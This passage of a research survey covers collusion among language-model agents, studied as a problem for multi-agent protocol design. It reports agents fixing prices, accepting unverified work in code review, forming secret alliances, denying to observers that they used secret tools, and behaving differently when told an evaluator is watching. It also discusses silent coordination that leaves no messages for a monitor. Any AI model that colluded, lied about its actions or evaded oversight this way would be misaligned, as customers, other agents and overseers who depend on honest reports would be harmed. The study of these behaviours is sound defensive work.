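The closest work on games is probably *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019), which studies secrets that only certain groups can recover, where taking part slightly lowers a player's utility. Under the paper's assumptions, in equilibrium either nobody takes part or the participants form a group that needs every member's share to recover the secret, because a player whose share isn't needed would do better by staying out. This shows who would help to recover a secret, but it doesn't replace a mediator.

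### Copies that make the same mistakes

Copies of the same weights with a single owner clearly belong on the list of coalitions. Whether copies with different owners also belong depends on how similarly they act.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that models gave to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on a leaderboard with 71 models, compared with a third of the time by chance. On another leaderboard with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. On the larger leaderboard, having the same developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement, and having the same base architecture with about 8.

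Agreement between families was also high. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when their developers and architectures differed. In the most extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has publicly stated a connection. A group that counts families by name could therefore count one family twice.

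Shared mistakes matter most for the theorems' limit on Byzantine agents, because an agent that misreads a message can do as much harm as one that lies. Nine agents with private channels can tolerate two Byzantine agents if nobody else deviates. If each agent makes a mistake in 1 of every 100 conversations, three or more will do so together in about 1 of every 12,000 when their errors are independent, but in 1 of every 100 when all nine are copies that fail on the same inputs.

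He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, make the same objection to Byzantine thresholds in a system where language models vote on changes to cloud infrastructure. Their rule requires voters from different model families. Without better evidence, the designer may treat the errors of two voters from the same family as perfectly correlated. In the paper's tests, the full system approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single model. This comparison doesn't show how much the mix of families contributed, because the system also weighted votes by reliability and gave some voters a veto. He and Yu work for the company behind the system and evaluated it themselves.

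### Agreeing without talking

Copies may also cheat together on purpose without exchanging messages. The test for a Nash equilibrium changes only one agent's strategy, so it is less useful to a copy that expects the others to reason as it does. In Chicken, ordinary drivers can't trust each other to ignore the mediator's cards and both yield, but two copies might do so if each expects the other to reach the same conclusion.

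Thinking alike can also make collusion harder. In Halpern's game, agents who pick 1 are rewarded only if exactly two agents pick 1, so five copies that all pick 1 get nothing. To get the reward, they would need a rule that assigns them different choices, such as having the two agents with the lowest seat numbers pick 1.

An exploratory forum post, *Measuring out-of-context Schelling coordination capabilities in large language models*, tested whether two copies of a model can agree on one of two options without communicating. Each copy was told that it had a twin who would see the same options in reverse order. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, only the smallest one beat chance. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 did much worse than chance because both copies tended to choose the first option on their own list, so they picked different options. Models that could reason first did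 well on pairs of English words. They usually chose the alphabetically first word, and their written reasoning confirmed that this was deliberate. They did less well on symbols and emojis, but still beat chance.

Identical weights and an identical rule weren't enough when the copies saw different lists. The successful rule didn't depend on shared weights, because any model that comes up with alphabetical order can use it. The post tested only a simple choice, and newer models may do better.

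Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on similar problems. Two randomly chosen players picked the same option considerably more often when all the models came from one family than when the group was mixed. More reasoning didn't help. One model produced long explanations and then often chose the first option on a shuffled list. Asking models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans made mixed groups perform at least as well as humans, so a shared instruction can partly make up for different weights.

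Analyses usually consider only small coalitions because large ones are hard to coordinate. This reason is weaker when copies can agree silently, since silent agreement takes no effort and leaves no messages for a monitor to find. Copies' tendency to make the same choices also threatens the secret sharing. If agents make up their own "random" numbers, a copy may be able to guess another copy's number and subtract it from a share to uncover the secret. Agents that run the same model should therefore take their random numbers from separate generators.

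### Different instructions

Most of the evidence on deliberate cooperation between copies comes from pricing experiments in which all the sellers collude against their customers. No coalition of sellers cheats the other sellers, so these experiments show only how easily copies coordinate.

Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, analyse a theoretical market in which two sellers, with no agreement between them, take price advice from the same model. The model has some tendency to recommend high prices, and retraining changes that tendency over time. The long-run outcome depends on how closely the model's answers follow the tendency, and they follow it more closely if the sellers set the model up to give reproducible answers. Below a critical level, the market always ends up competitive. Above it, the market can settle at either competitive or collusive prices, depending on the model's initial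 tendency.

The instructions given to sellers often matter in experiments. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) had agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 set prices repeatedly. The researchers made an agent patient or short-sighted by telling it to maximise profits over a longer or shorter period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
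| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to data on rivals' past prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents of different sizes (32 and 14 billion parameters) | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Giving one of two agents a shorter horizon more than halved the price increase, but pairing a large model with a small one hardly changed it. The larger model led and the smaller one followed, although they took longer to settle. Both models were based on DeepSeek-R1, so this doesn't show what would happen between models from unrelated families. Five patient agents failed to sustain high prices, so shared weights and similar instructions don't guarantee that a large group will cooperate.

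Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that seemingly harmless phrases in the instructions substantially affected how far agents raised prices. Owners who write their own instructions may therefore unintentionally make copies behave differently and so make collusion harder, but they lose this protection if they all use the same template.

### Different memories

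*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a copy's history matters. Two agents each checked a separate piece of code for bugs, then decided whether to accept or reject the other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept only after seeing the other's complete record of its work, but the messages were too short to contain it. The agents earned points for correctly judging whether the other had done its task properly, which usually favoured accepting. Cahyono counted it as collusion when both accepted despite this rule.

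Once a pair had colluded twice, he saved its history and replayed it with one change. In one test, he stopped the reward and erased one agent's memory, in effect replacing that agent with a fresh copy of the same model. The fresh copy never accepted unverified work. The agent that kept its memory still accepted it in 73% of its decisions with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 56% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Two agents with identical weights, doing the same job in the same conversation, therefore behaved differently.

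When the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept too. Cahyono also replaced the missing agent with a different model. The table shows the share of runs in which the new pair colluded at least twice within five rounds.

| Agent that kept its memory | Fresh GPT-6-Luna | Fresh DeepSeek | Fresh Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| DeepSeek | 93% | 100% | 100% |
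| Gemini | 47% | 100% | 87% |

A GPT-6-Luna agent resumed colluding more often with a fresh DeepSeek agent than with a fresh copy of itself. Sharing weights seems to have mattered less than how readily the newcomer's model accepted unverified work.

If the reward had stopped, erasing both memories ended the collusion in every case. If the reward continued, fresh pairs could start colluding again, and DeepSeek pairs colluded in 79% of the rounds that followed. Erasing only part of the memory usually left the collusion in place. Removing past conversations stopped it completely for GPT-6-Luna but had no effect on DeepSeek.

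The experiment used one kind of task, and the agents kept a full transcript. Cahyono also selected pairs that had started colluding fairly quickly, which may exaggerate how persistent collusion is. The agents could follow the rule only by rejecting everything, so accepting a summary could have been a sensible adaptation. When he told them that they could now send complete records, they rejected faulty work almost as reliably as fresh agents did.

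### Which copies should count together?

Copies controlled by the same owner should count as one player, even if their instructions or memories differ, because the owner can change both. The agreement should also be strongly resilient against these copies, as it should be against hijacked agents.

The experiments give little reason to expect copies with different owners to collude for gain whenever they meet. They have different instructions and memories, and a deviation that benefits one owner may hurt another. But the copies share any weakness in the weights, and their owners can't easily remove it, so a message that tricks one copy will probably trick others that read it, even if their owners are rivals. A cautious designer would therefore plan for the possibility that all the copies become Byzantine together, even without expecting them to collude.

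This makes an agent from a new family more valuable than another copy. In the group with families of five, three and one, replacing one of the five copies with an agent from a fourth family changes the sizes to four, three, one and one. The agents can then correct the errors of any one family without a punishment or a broadcast channel. The original agreement with a mediator must still survive that family's failure, which is demanding if the family has four of the nine seats. The new agent must also fail independently of the others. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that coming from a different developer is weak evidence of independence, so a designer would do better to compare the models' mistakes before admitting the new one.

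## What changes when messages cannot be verified?

An agent that receives a message may be unable to check whether the sender's claims about its private information are true, whether the sender followed the protocol, or whether a fellow conspirator will keep a promise. A mediator can't detect false claims about private information either, so agents are no worse off in this respect without one. Agents can use cryptography to detect most departures from a protocol made up of calculations, but not departures from instructions in ordinary language. The inability to enforce promises mainly weakens coalitions.

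### False claims about private information

A mediator knows only what the agents report. If a purchasing agent claims that its owner will pay at most $100, the mediator can't inspect the owner's accounts. It can only compare the claim with other agents' reports, which helps only if those agents also know the owner's limit.

In *Resilient Information Aggregation*, Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023) work out how much a mediator can learn by comparing reports from senders who may collude. In their model, n senders observe the same fact, called the state, and report it to the mediator. The mediator then recommends one of two actions to a receiver who doesn't know the state. Everyone's payoff depends on the state and the receiver's action. The receiver follows the recommendation only if it expects to do at least as well as it would by always taking the same action.

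If fewer than half the senders can collude, the mediator can believe the majority, so it can use any rule that the receiver is willing to follow, whatever the senders' preferences. If half or more can collude, the rules it can use depend on those preferences.

In an example adapted from the paper, four agents inspect a machine that is either sound or faulty, and any two of them may collude. Agent 1 works for the seller and always wants a sale, while Agent 4 works for a rival and never wants one. Agents 2 and 3 want a sale only if the machine is sound. The mediator follows any report that at least three agents make, and tosses a coin if they split evenly.

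If the machine is faulty, agent 1 would like to create a tie, because that raises the chance of a sale from 0 to 1/2. But it needs a partner, and the other three agents don't want the buyer to buy a faulty machine. If the machine is sound, agent 4 can't find a partner either. The rule is therefore 2-resilient, and the buyer always makes the right decision.

Now suppose that agents 1 and 2 both always want a sale, and agents 3 and 4 never do. Let s be the probability of a sale when all four report "sound", f the probability when all four report "faulty", and q the probability when agents 1 and 2 report "sound" and the others "faulty". If the machine is faulty, agents 1 and 2 can produce this split by lying, so q must be at most f. If it is sound, agents 3 and 4 can produce the same split, so q must be at least s. Therefore

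s ≤ q ≤ f.

The buyer would have to be at least as likely to buy a faulty machine as a sound one, so the reports are useless to it. The same limit applies to the original four agents under strong 2-resilience, because agent 1 might control agent 2, and agent 4 might control agent 3.

Arieli and colleagues prove that collusion always imposes conditions of this simple form. Let xᵢ be the probability that the receiver takes the first action in state i. The condition xᵢ ≤ xⱼ applies if some set of reports could come from either state, with at most k senders lying, and two things hold:

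- in state i, every liar would want the first action to be less likely;
- in state j, every liar would want it to be more likely.

If a rule meets all these conditions and the receiver is willing to follow it, the rule can be made k-resilient. The number of possible coalitions grows exponentially with the number of senders, but with m states there are at most about m² conditions, so a designer can efficiently find the best rule for the receiver.

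In this model, any disagreement proves that somebody lied. If the senders observe different things, honest reports can also differ, and what a sender wants may depend on who is in its coalition. Arieli and colleagues give an example in which five senders each see a random bit, and all want the receiver's action to match the majority of the bits. Suppose the bits are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. If senders 1, 2 and 3 pool their information, they know that the majority is 0. If sender 1 instead joins senders 4 and 5, they see one 0 and two 1s. The majority is 1 unless both remaining bits are 0, so sender 1 puts the probability that the majority is 1 at 3/4. The paper's method extends to such cases only if each sender wants the same action in every coalition it might join.

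### Evidence that a sender can withhold

A sender with evidence can prove a claim or keep quiet. In 1981 the economists Grossman and Milgrom showed why keeping quiet may not help. A seller with the best product has a reason to prove its quality. Buyers then infer that a silent seller has something worse, so the seller with the next best product also provides proof, and so on until only the seller with the worst product has nothing to gain from proving its quality.

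In *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, Gieczewski and Titova (2026) show that this sceptical reading of silence is sometimes implausible. Their model has only one sender, and its "coalitions" are groups of types (the different things the sender might privately know), not groups of colluding agents.

In one example, a politician in office knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would suit the voter better. Each is equally likely to be the better one, and the politician can either prove which it is or say nothing. The politician cares only about staying in office. The voter gets 1 from electing the better challenger, 0 from electing the other and 0.9 from re-electing the politician. In one equilibrium, the politician stays silent and wins. In another, the voter treats silence as a sign that one particular challenger is better, so the politician loses office either way and the voter learns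 the truth.

Gieczewski and Titova reject an equilibrium if some group of types could gain from an announcement that only its own members are able and willing to make. The equilibrium in which the voter learns the truth fails this test because both types of politician would gain by announcing that they will stay silent whatever they know. A voter who believes this announcement learns nothing from silence and prefers the politician's 0.9 to an average of 0.5 from a challenger.

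The same test can also favour disclosure. In another example, the sender benefits from proving that its quality is high but loses by revealing an unrelated detail. All types could stay silent, but the high-quality types would gain by proving their quality and nothing else. In general, the types that can get the highest payoff by using evidence only they have are the first to separate from the rest. The next group then does the same among the types that remain. Some games have no equilibrium that passes the test.

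For AI agents, evidence might be a signed receipt or a complete log. Such evidence would prevent false claims about what it records, but other agents would still have to decide what to infer when an agent doesn't produce it. Neither paper covers collusion among senders who hold evidence.

### Detecting departures from a protocol

An agent can also cheat during the calculation. For example, a dealer in a secret-sharing scheme can hand out shares that don't lie on one line, so different pairs of agents recover different secrets. Verifiable secret sharing prevents this.

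In one version, the dealer also gives each agent a share of a second, random line, which serves as a mask. The agents then jointly draw a random multiplier. Each agent multiplies its share of the secret by the multiplier, adds its share of the mask and announces the result. The table uses the line 4 + 5x from the earlier example, the mask 1 + 3x and a multiplier of 2, with arithmetic that wraps around at 7.

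| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the secret | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Share of the mask | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Announced value | 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The announced values lie on the line 2 + 6x, and they reveal nothing about the secret because the mask is random. If the dealer had given agent 4 a share of 1 instead of 3, agent 4 would have announced 1, which is not on the line. A dishonest dealer can choose a mask that hides its fault for at most one multiplier, so here it escapes detection at most one time in seven. Larger numbers make this chance negligible.

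A value that doesn't fit could also mean that agent 4 lied about its shares. The dealer must then publish those shares. The cheat learns nothing new from this, because it is either the dealer or agent 4, and both already know the shares. Once the dealer has passed the test, it can no longer change the secret.

When agents sign their messages, recipients can compare them and prove to anyone that an agent told them different things, as the spoiler does in Byzantine agreement. But a signature proves only who signed a message, not that the message is true, and it can't prove that an agent deliberately withheld a message.

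A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, an agent can prove that it knows how to colour a map with three colours so that no neighbouring regions match:

1. The agent swaps the three colours at random and seals each region's colour cryptographically, so that others can't read it and the agent can't change it.
2. Another agent picks a border, and the first agent opens the seals on the two regions beside it.
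3. The colours must differ. Because the agent shuffled them, they reveal nothing about the original colouring.
4. They repeat this many times, with a new shuffle each time.

If the map has 100 borders and the agent has no valid colouring, each round has at least a 1 in 100 chance of catching it. Its chance of passing 1,000 rounds is at most about 1 in 23,000. Such a map can encode the claim that the agent's message follows correctly from its sealed private values, so others can check the calculation without seeing those values.

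These checks don't ensure that the private values were true. *Hidden-Role Games* (2023) studies games in which some players' loyalties are secret. It describes protocols, based on verifiable secret sharing, in which a dishonest minority can do nothing except choose the information it enters.

### Instructions in ordinary language

All these checks require an exact rule for what an agent should send. An instruction such as "review the other agent's work carefully and report any problems" doesn't provide one, because two honest agents can follow it and write different reports, and even the same model may answer the same request differently.

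*Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) notes that the classical guarantees for reaching agreement despite Byzantine agents concern deterministic algorithms, and that it is unclear how they carry over to language models, whose outputs are partly random and depend on their prompts. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) counts an agent as Byzantine even if it follows the protocol but gives wrong answers through limited ability. The other agents can't tell such errors from deliberate manipulation.

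Unverifiable messages are a problem for protocols that rely on punishment. Suppose a checker compares each of an agent's 20 messages with its own answer, and an honest agent disagrees with it 5% of the time, independently for each message. If one disagreement triggers the punishment, an honest agent gets punished in 64% of conversations. If the checker allows up to three disagreements, this falls to 1.6%, but an agent that falsifies one message and is otherwise honest then escapes punishment about 93% of the time.

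The agents could define the protocol more exactly by fixing the model's weights, its prompt and its random numbers. If the computation is reproducible, a second agent can repeat it and compare the outputs. A match proves that the agreed model produced the message, but not that the message is true or that the model followed the prompt. The second agent would also have to see the prompt, which might contain the private information the protocol is supposed to protect.

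A better solution is to let ordinary software run the protocol. The language model supplies its private information at the start and chooses an action at the end, while the software deals the shares and does the calculations. Other agents can then check every step the software performs.

### Promises between conspirators

Conspirators who trade a bribe for help have to trust each other, and verification removes only part of that need. For example, if one agent sells another its share of a secret, the verification that exposes false shares also lets the buyer check that the share is genuine, but it doesn't make the buyer pay.

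Hubáček and Yeo prove a related result about extortion. Suppose one player can destroy another's deposit and demands money for releasing it. The victim can't be sure that the extortionist will release the deposit after being paid. A method that guaranteed both the payment and the release would solve the fair exchange problem, which is impossible without a trusted third party. Two conspirators who want to exchange a bribe for help face the same difficulty.

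Some coalitions can hold together without promises. In Halpern's game, agents gain from picking 1 only when exactly two of them do, so either partner would lose its reward by backing out.

A device that enforces promises doesn't lower the general thresholds for cheap talk, because they already account for joint deviations by agents who might betray one another. But it can allow larger coalitions to form, and it leaves agreements that are only coalition-proof unprotected. In the four-card lottery in Chicken, for example, the drivers could use deposits to commit to both yielding.

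### Deposits that depend on unverifiable reports

Hubáček and Yeo's deposit scheme extends beyond Chicken to any two-player game. The smart contract can draw a joint action at random and announce it publicly. As in Chicken, each player's report after the game decides whether the other gets its deposit back.

The deposit must exceed the most a player could gain by disobeying. Hubáček and Yeo set it at the player's highest payoff in the game, minus the lowest payoff an announcement might give that player, plus 1. If the contract always announces "both yield" in Chicken, the deposit is 7 − 6 + 1 = 2. Their example uses a deposit of 10, but 2 is enough, because a driver who dares then ends up with 7 − 2 = 5 instead of the 6 from yielding.

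The contract can't observe the game, so it relies on reports it can't verify. A player's report affects only the other player's deposit, so it neither gains nor loses money by lying. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, but so is every other combination of reports, including one in which two obedient players accuse each other. Hubáček and Yeo assume that players report honestly, and suggest that concern for their reputations would give them a reason to do so. Destroying both deposits after any complaint would discourage honest reports, because a player that reported cheating would lose its own deposit.

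Since the announcement is public, the players can also agree to ignore it. If the contract announced "both dare", which gives each driver 0, both drivers would yield instead and then falsely confirm that they had obeyed. Hubáček and Yeo therefore allow only Pareto-optimal outcomes, in which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. In Chicken, this rules out "both dare" but permits the other three outcomes. With honest reporting, the players have no reason to disobey, either alone or together.

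This prevents the pair from renegotiating, but it doesn't protect anyone outside the pair. If two sellers use the protocol to keep prices high, the outcome that is Pareto-optimal for them may be bad for their customers.

Hubáček and Yeo leave games with more players for future work. In one simple extension, everyone would report on everyone else, but a coalition could then confirm its members' false claims or accuse an outsider. The designer would also need deposits large enough to offset what any coalition could gain.

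### Extortion with a second contract

Each player controls whether the other gets its deposit back, which makes extortion possible. A plain threat is ineffective, but the extortionist can make it binding with a second smart contract. Suppose the extortionist demands 4 coins and locks up 5 of its own in the second contract. To get the 5 coins back, the extortionist must report that the victim obeyed if the victim pays, and destroy the victim's deposit if the victim refuses. The second contract can enforce this because the reports go to a smart contract, whereas the players' moves in the original game may not be observable by any contract.

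The victim can respond with a counter-threat. The extortionist can't recover its 5 coins until the victim decides whether to pay, so the victim can demand money for making that decision and lock up coins of its own to make the demand binding. If the extortionist has no more money than the victim, the victim can match every threat, and the extortionist runs out first.

Hubáček and Yeo conclude that their protocol is safe from this kind of extortion if every announced outcome gives both players the same payoff. In Chicken, the contract can safely announce "both yield", but not an outcome that gives one driver 7 and the other 2, because the richer driver could extort money from the poorer one. If courts can punish extortion, the victim won't pay more than it would cost to sue, so low legal fees keep demands small.

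These conclusions assume that players start with equal funds, can't bring in money from outside, and can't hide who they are. An AI agent with a wealthy owner might easily bring in outside money, and could then outspend the victim even when the game gives them equal payoffs. The public record would still provide evidence of extortion, but a court might have to distinguish the threat from an ordinary financial contract.

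### Protocols that remove private channels

AI agents can signal to each other secretly, but this doesn't lower the thresholds for cheap talk, because Abraham and colleagues already allow coalition members to communicate privately. Secret signalling may, however, make larger coalitions possible than the designer planned for.

Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005), in *Collusion-Free Protocols*, try to stop conspirators from communicating during a game. In poker, for example, two players gain an unfair advantage if they know each other's cards. The paper compares a protocol with an ideal game in which each player sits in an isolated room and communicates only with a trusted dealer. Even in this ideal game, conspirators can plan beforehand, talk afterwards and convey information through their moves. A collusion-free protocol must give them no other way to coordinate.

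The protocol has two stages. In the first, before anyone receives a card, the players make all the protocol's random choices. Talking to each other at this stage helps conspirators no more than talking before the game. In the second stage, each move has exactly one acceptable message, and the player must attach a zero-knowledge proof that can take only one form. If a player sends anything else, the honest players stop the game.

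The proofs require secret keys that a player's accomplices don't know. So at the end of the first stage, the players exchange random values in sealed envelopes, and each player's key depends on the values it receives. All the envelopes must be on the table before anyone opens one. After that, the players communicate only by broadcast.

Lepinski and colleagues prove that this works, under standard cryptographic assumptions, for any finite game in which everyone can see every move. They also prove that the envelopes, the finite length and the visible moves are all necessary in general. Ordinary poker has a collusion-free protocol because everyone can see which cards a player chooses to replace. It would not have one if the others could see only how many cards the player replaced.

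The protocols that replace a mediator when fewer than half the agents collude need private channels between every pair of agents. Alwen, Katz and colleagues, in *Collusion-Preserving Computation*, point out that collusion-free protocols are generally impossible when all the parties have such channels. A designer therefore can't simply add collusion-freeness to those protocols. Collusion-freeness would also be hard to achieve with language models that write freely, because the method requires every message to have only one acceptable form. Even if the agents used a strict format during the protocol, their owners would have to ensure that the agents had no other way to communicate.

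## What have experiments and incidents with language-model agents shown?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which language-model agents replace a mediator with one of these protocols. In such an experiment, the agents would use secret sharing to compute private recommendations and then act on them, and researchers would measure whether coalitions of a given size gain by cheating. Ordinary software could do most of the computing, so the open questions are whether the agents would respond sensibly when somebody cheats, decline to join a coalition, and report honestly. Researchers have tested these behaviors separately, in games without secret sharing.

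### How agents react to a broken promise

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had four language models play a Stag Hunt. An agent that hunts a hare always gets a payoff of 3. An agent that hunts the stag gets 10 if all four hunt it and nothing otherwise. Each game had five rounds, and in each round the agents each broadcast one word and then chose what to hunt. The study covers 720 games and six model families, with 20 games per condition for each group of models.

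No coalition can gain by breaking an agreement to hunt the stag, because 10 is the highest payoff. But the agreement isn't 1-immune, since one agent that hunts a hare leaves the others with nothing, and a mediator couldn't prevent this. El Mir and colleagues tested this weakness by replacing one or two of the models with a script that always broadcast "stag" but hunted a hare. The script is a Byzantine agent rather than a rational one, since it got 3 per round while agents in games without it averaged 8.

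The other agents could see every past action, so after the first round they knew about the betrayal. From then on, each would have done best to hunt hares. The table shows how often they hunted the stag instead.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No betrayer | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One betrayer | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two betrayers | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |

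El Mir and colleagues report that 50% of choices were cooperative when there was one betrayer, but this average includes the first round, before anyone had been betrayed. Over the last four rounds, the share was about 38%.

Few models behaved like the average. El Mir and colleagues counted how often each model hunted only hares after the first betrayal. The table totals their results for groups of four with one betrayer.

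| Model | Games in which it hunted only hares after the betrayal |
|---|---|
| Mixtral | 45 of 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34 of 34 |
| GPT-4o | 27 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 of 17 |
| Qwen2.5 | 11 of 44 |
| Llama 3.3 | 3 of 13 |

In 12 of its 27 games, GPT-4o hunted hares from the first round, before any betrayal. It was less consistent in groups of five and six, where it switched permanently in only 10 of 27 games. In the first group of models, Qwen and Llama earned 0.45 per round, compared with 2.42 for Mixtral and DeepSeek. In the fifth round of one game, a Qwen agent noted that the same player had kept hunting hares, but took the repeated promises as a possible sign of growing trust.

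Protocols that rely on punishment assume that agents will stop cooperating once they detect cheating. In the Stag Hunt, two of the six models usually kept cooperating, even though stopping was in each agent's own interest. A punishment that also hurts the punisher would probably be even less reliable. But most of these models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

### What agents infer from messages they can't see

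El Mir and colleagues also restricted which broadcasts each agent could read, this time without a betrayer. In a ring, each agent read only its two neighbours' broadcasts. In a star, one agent read every broadcast and the others read only that agent's. The table shows how often all four hunted the stag.

| Who sees whose words | Agents told about the arrangement | Agents not told |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees everything | 70% | 100% |
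| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

They conclude that cooperation collapsed because the agents knew about the hidden messages, not because they lacked the information. However, the prompts also differed in other ways. Those for informed agents asked them to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate, while the other prompts left out the number of players. The wording affected cooperation even when nothing was hidden (70% and 100% in the first row), but it is unlikely to explain the whole drop from 70% to 5% among informed agents.

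Adding a betrayer to the star network had surprisingly little effect on cooperation, as describing the network to the agents had already caused most of the drop. Informed agents hunted the stag 24% of the time without a betrayer, 28% with a betrayer at the edge and 13% with one at the centre.

A secret-sharing protocol hides most messages from each agent by design. Geffner and Halpern's protocol for sequential equilibrium also requires each agent to believe that the others are finishing the calculation correctly where it cannot see them. The informed models seem to have assumed the opposite. A designer may therefore need to explain why the hidden messages are harmless, or have software handle them without the model.

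### Will agents join a coalition?

A threshold is useful only if the designer can estimate how many agents would collude. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents a chance to form a secret alliance and counted how many accepted. The agents played two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and claim they match a target card, and the next player can challenge the claim. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a shared river, and can freeze one another for a few steps.

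The offer was either a private channel to one other player or a secret strategic hint for the pair. An agent that accepted chose a partner, and the alliance formed only if the partner accepted too. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. A neutral version offered the same private, exclusive access without calling it unfair. The last four rows come from a later test of newer models in Liar's Bar.

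| Model | Channel, called unfair | Hint, called unfair | Channel, neutral | Hint, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models from Mistral, Meta and Qwen | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 58% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 49% |
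| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Newer models refused the unfair offer more often, but every model accepted the neutral channel at least half the time. Accepting a neutral offer isn't clearly collusion, because an agent might think the tool is a legitimate part of the game. However, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't accept every tool they were offered, since they accepted harmless analysis and guidance tools with the same neutral wording at most 37% of the time.

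Agents often accepted the tool while acknowledging that it was unfair. Zeng and Rudzicz collected 40 explanations from GPT-4.1 for accepting and 40 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 for refusing. Both models frequently mentioned unfairness, but GPT-4.1 then cited the strategic benefit, while Claude gave fairness as its reason to refuse. GPT-4.1's choice depended partly on its instruction to maximise survival and points. When the researchers removed that instruction, it accepted the hint only 14% of the time. In a separate sample of 20 offers without the instruction, it refused 18 times and mentioned fairness every time.

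An agent also needs a partner that agrees to collude. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of the hint, but only 3% of its own invitations led to an alliance, because it nearly always invited Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused. DeepSeek-R1 had the same problem. In a group with several model families, one family that refuses invitations can therefore prevent some coalitions, at least until the other agents learn to invite different partners.

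Zeng and Rudzicz tested how alliances used the tools, but only with four small open-weight models. In Liar's Bar, the private channel cut the rate at which allies challenged other players' claims from 98% to 31% and raised their average score from about 10 to 32 points per game. In about 80% of their private messages, allies shared information about their cards, and in 74% they promised not to challenge each other. In Cleanup, players outside the alliance almost stopped cleaning and freezing others, and their scores levelled off.

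The allied pairs gained so much by sharing their cards that the original way of playing was evidently not 2-resilient. There was therefore no safe agreement for cheap talk to preserve, and the alliances didn't break a protocol meant to protect the group.

### Do agents admit what they did?

Some enforcement schemes, such as Hubáček and Yeo's deposits, rely on honest reports. Zeng and Rudzicz tested a related kind of report by asking the four newer models whether they had accepted a secret tool. All the agents they asked had accepted one after a neutral offer.

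The researchers varied whether an observer could check the record or saw only the agent's answer. They also varied whether the agent would lose 10 points if the observer found that it had accepted. The table shows how often agents denied accepting when the observer saw only their answer.

| Model | Channel, no penalty | Channel, penalty | Hint, no penalty | Hint, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13% | 40% | 0% | 7% |
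| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 13% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage is based on 15 earlier acceptances, or nine for Claude Sonnet 5's hints, so small differences mean little. But two of the four models often lied about the channel even when telling the truth would not have hurt them. The agents almost never lied when the observer could check the record, so a signed log would be much safer than a report that nobody can check.

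Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes denied having accepted tools that were fair and open to everyone, so its denials may not have been attempts to protect an alliance. The researchers warn that their test doesn't establish hidden intent. How often agents make false reports matters more than why they make them if a scheme needs accurate reports.

Agents may also behave differently when they know someone is watching. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the unfair hint 68% of the time when the prompt didn't mention an evaluator, but 36% of the time when told that an evaluator could inspect its decision. Claude Sonnet 5 refused even neutral offers whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluator, including one that couldn't inspect the decision. Designers who rely on openly supervised tests may therefore underestimate how large coalitions are likely to be.

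### Does a private channel help a coalition?

The definitions of resilience assume that coalition members can talk privately and will use what they learn as well as possible. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested what language models do with a private channel in cooperative tasks, such as dividing software work, transferring hospital patients and scheduling meetings. The agents talk, then each chooses an action, and the researchers can calculate each agent's reward.

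They measure harm to the group by its regret, which is the best achievable total reward minus the total the group actually gets. When no exact optimum is available, the result without collusion serves as the benchmark. To measure who benefits, they first calculate how much more each agent could have earned by changing only its own action. With the other actions written x₋ᵢ, agent i's regret is

δᵢ = max over a of rᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) − rᵢ(x),

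where rᵢ is its reward and x is what everyone did. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the outsiders minus the average regret of its members. For example, if each member could have earned 1 more and each outsider 3 more, the coalition has an advantage of 2.

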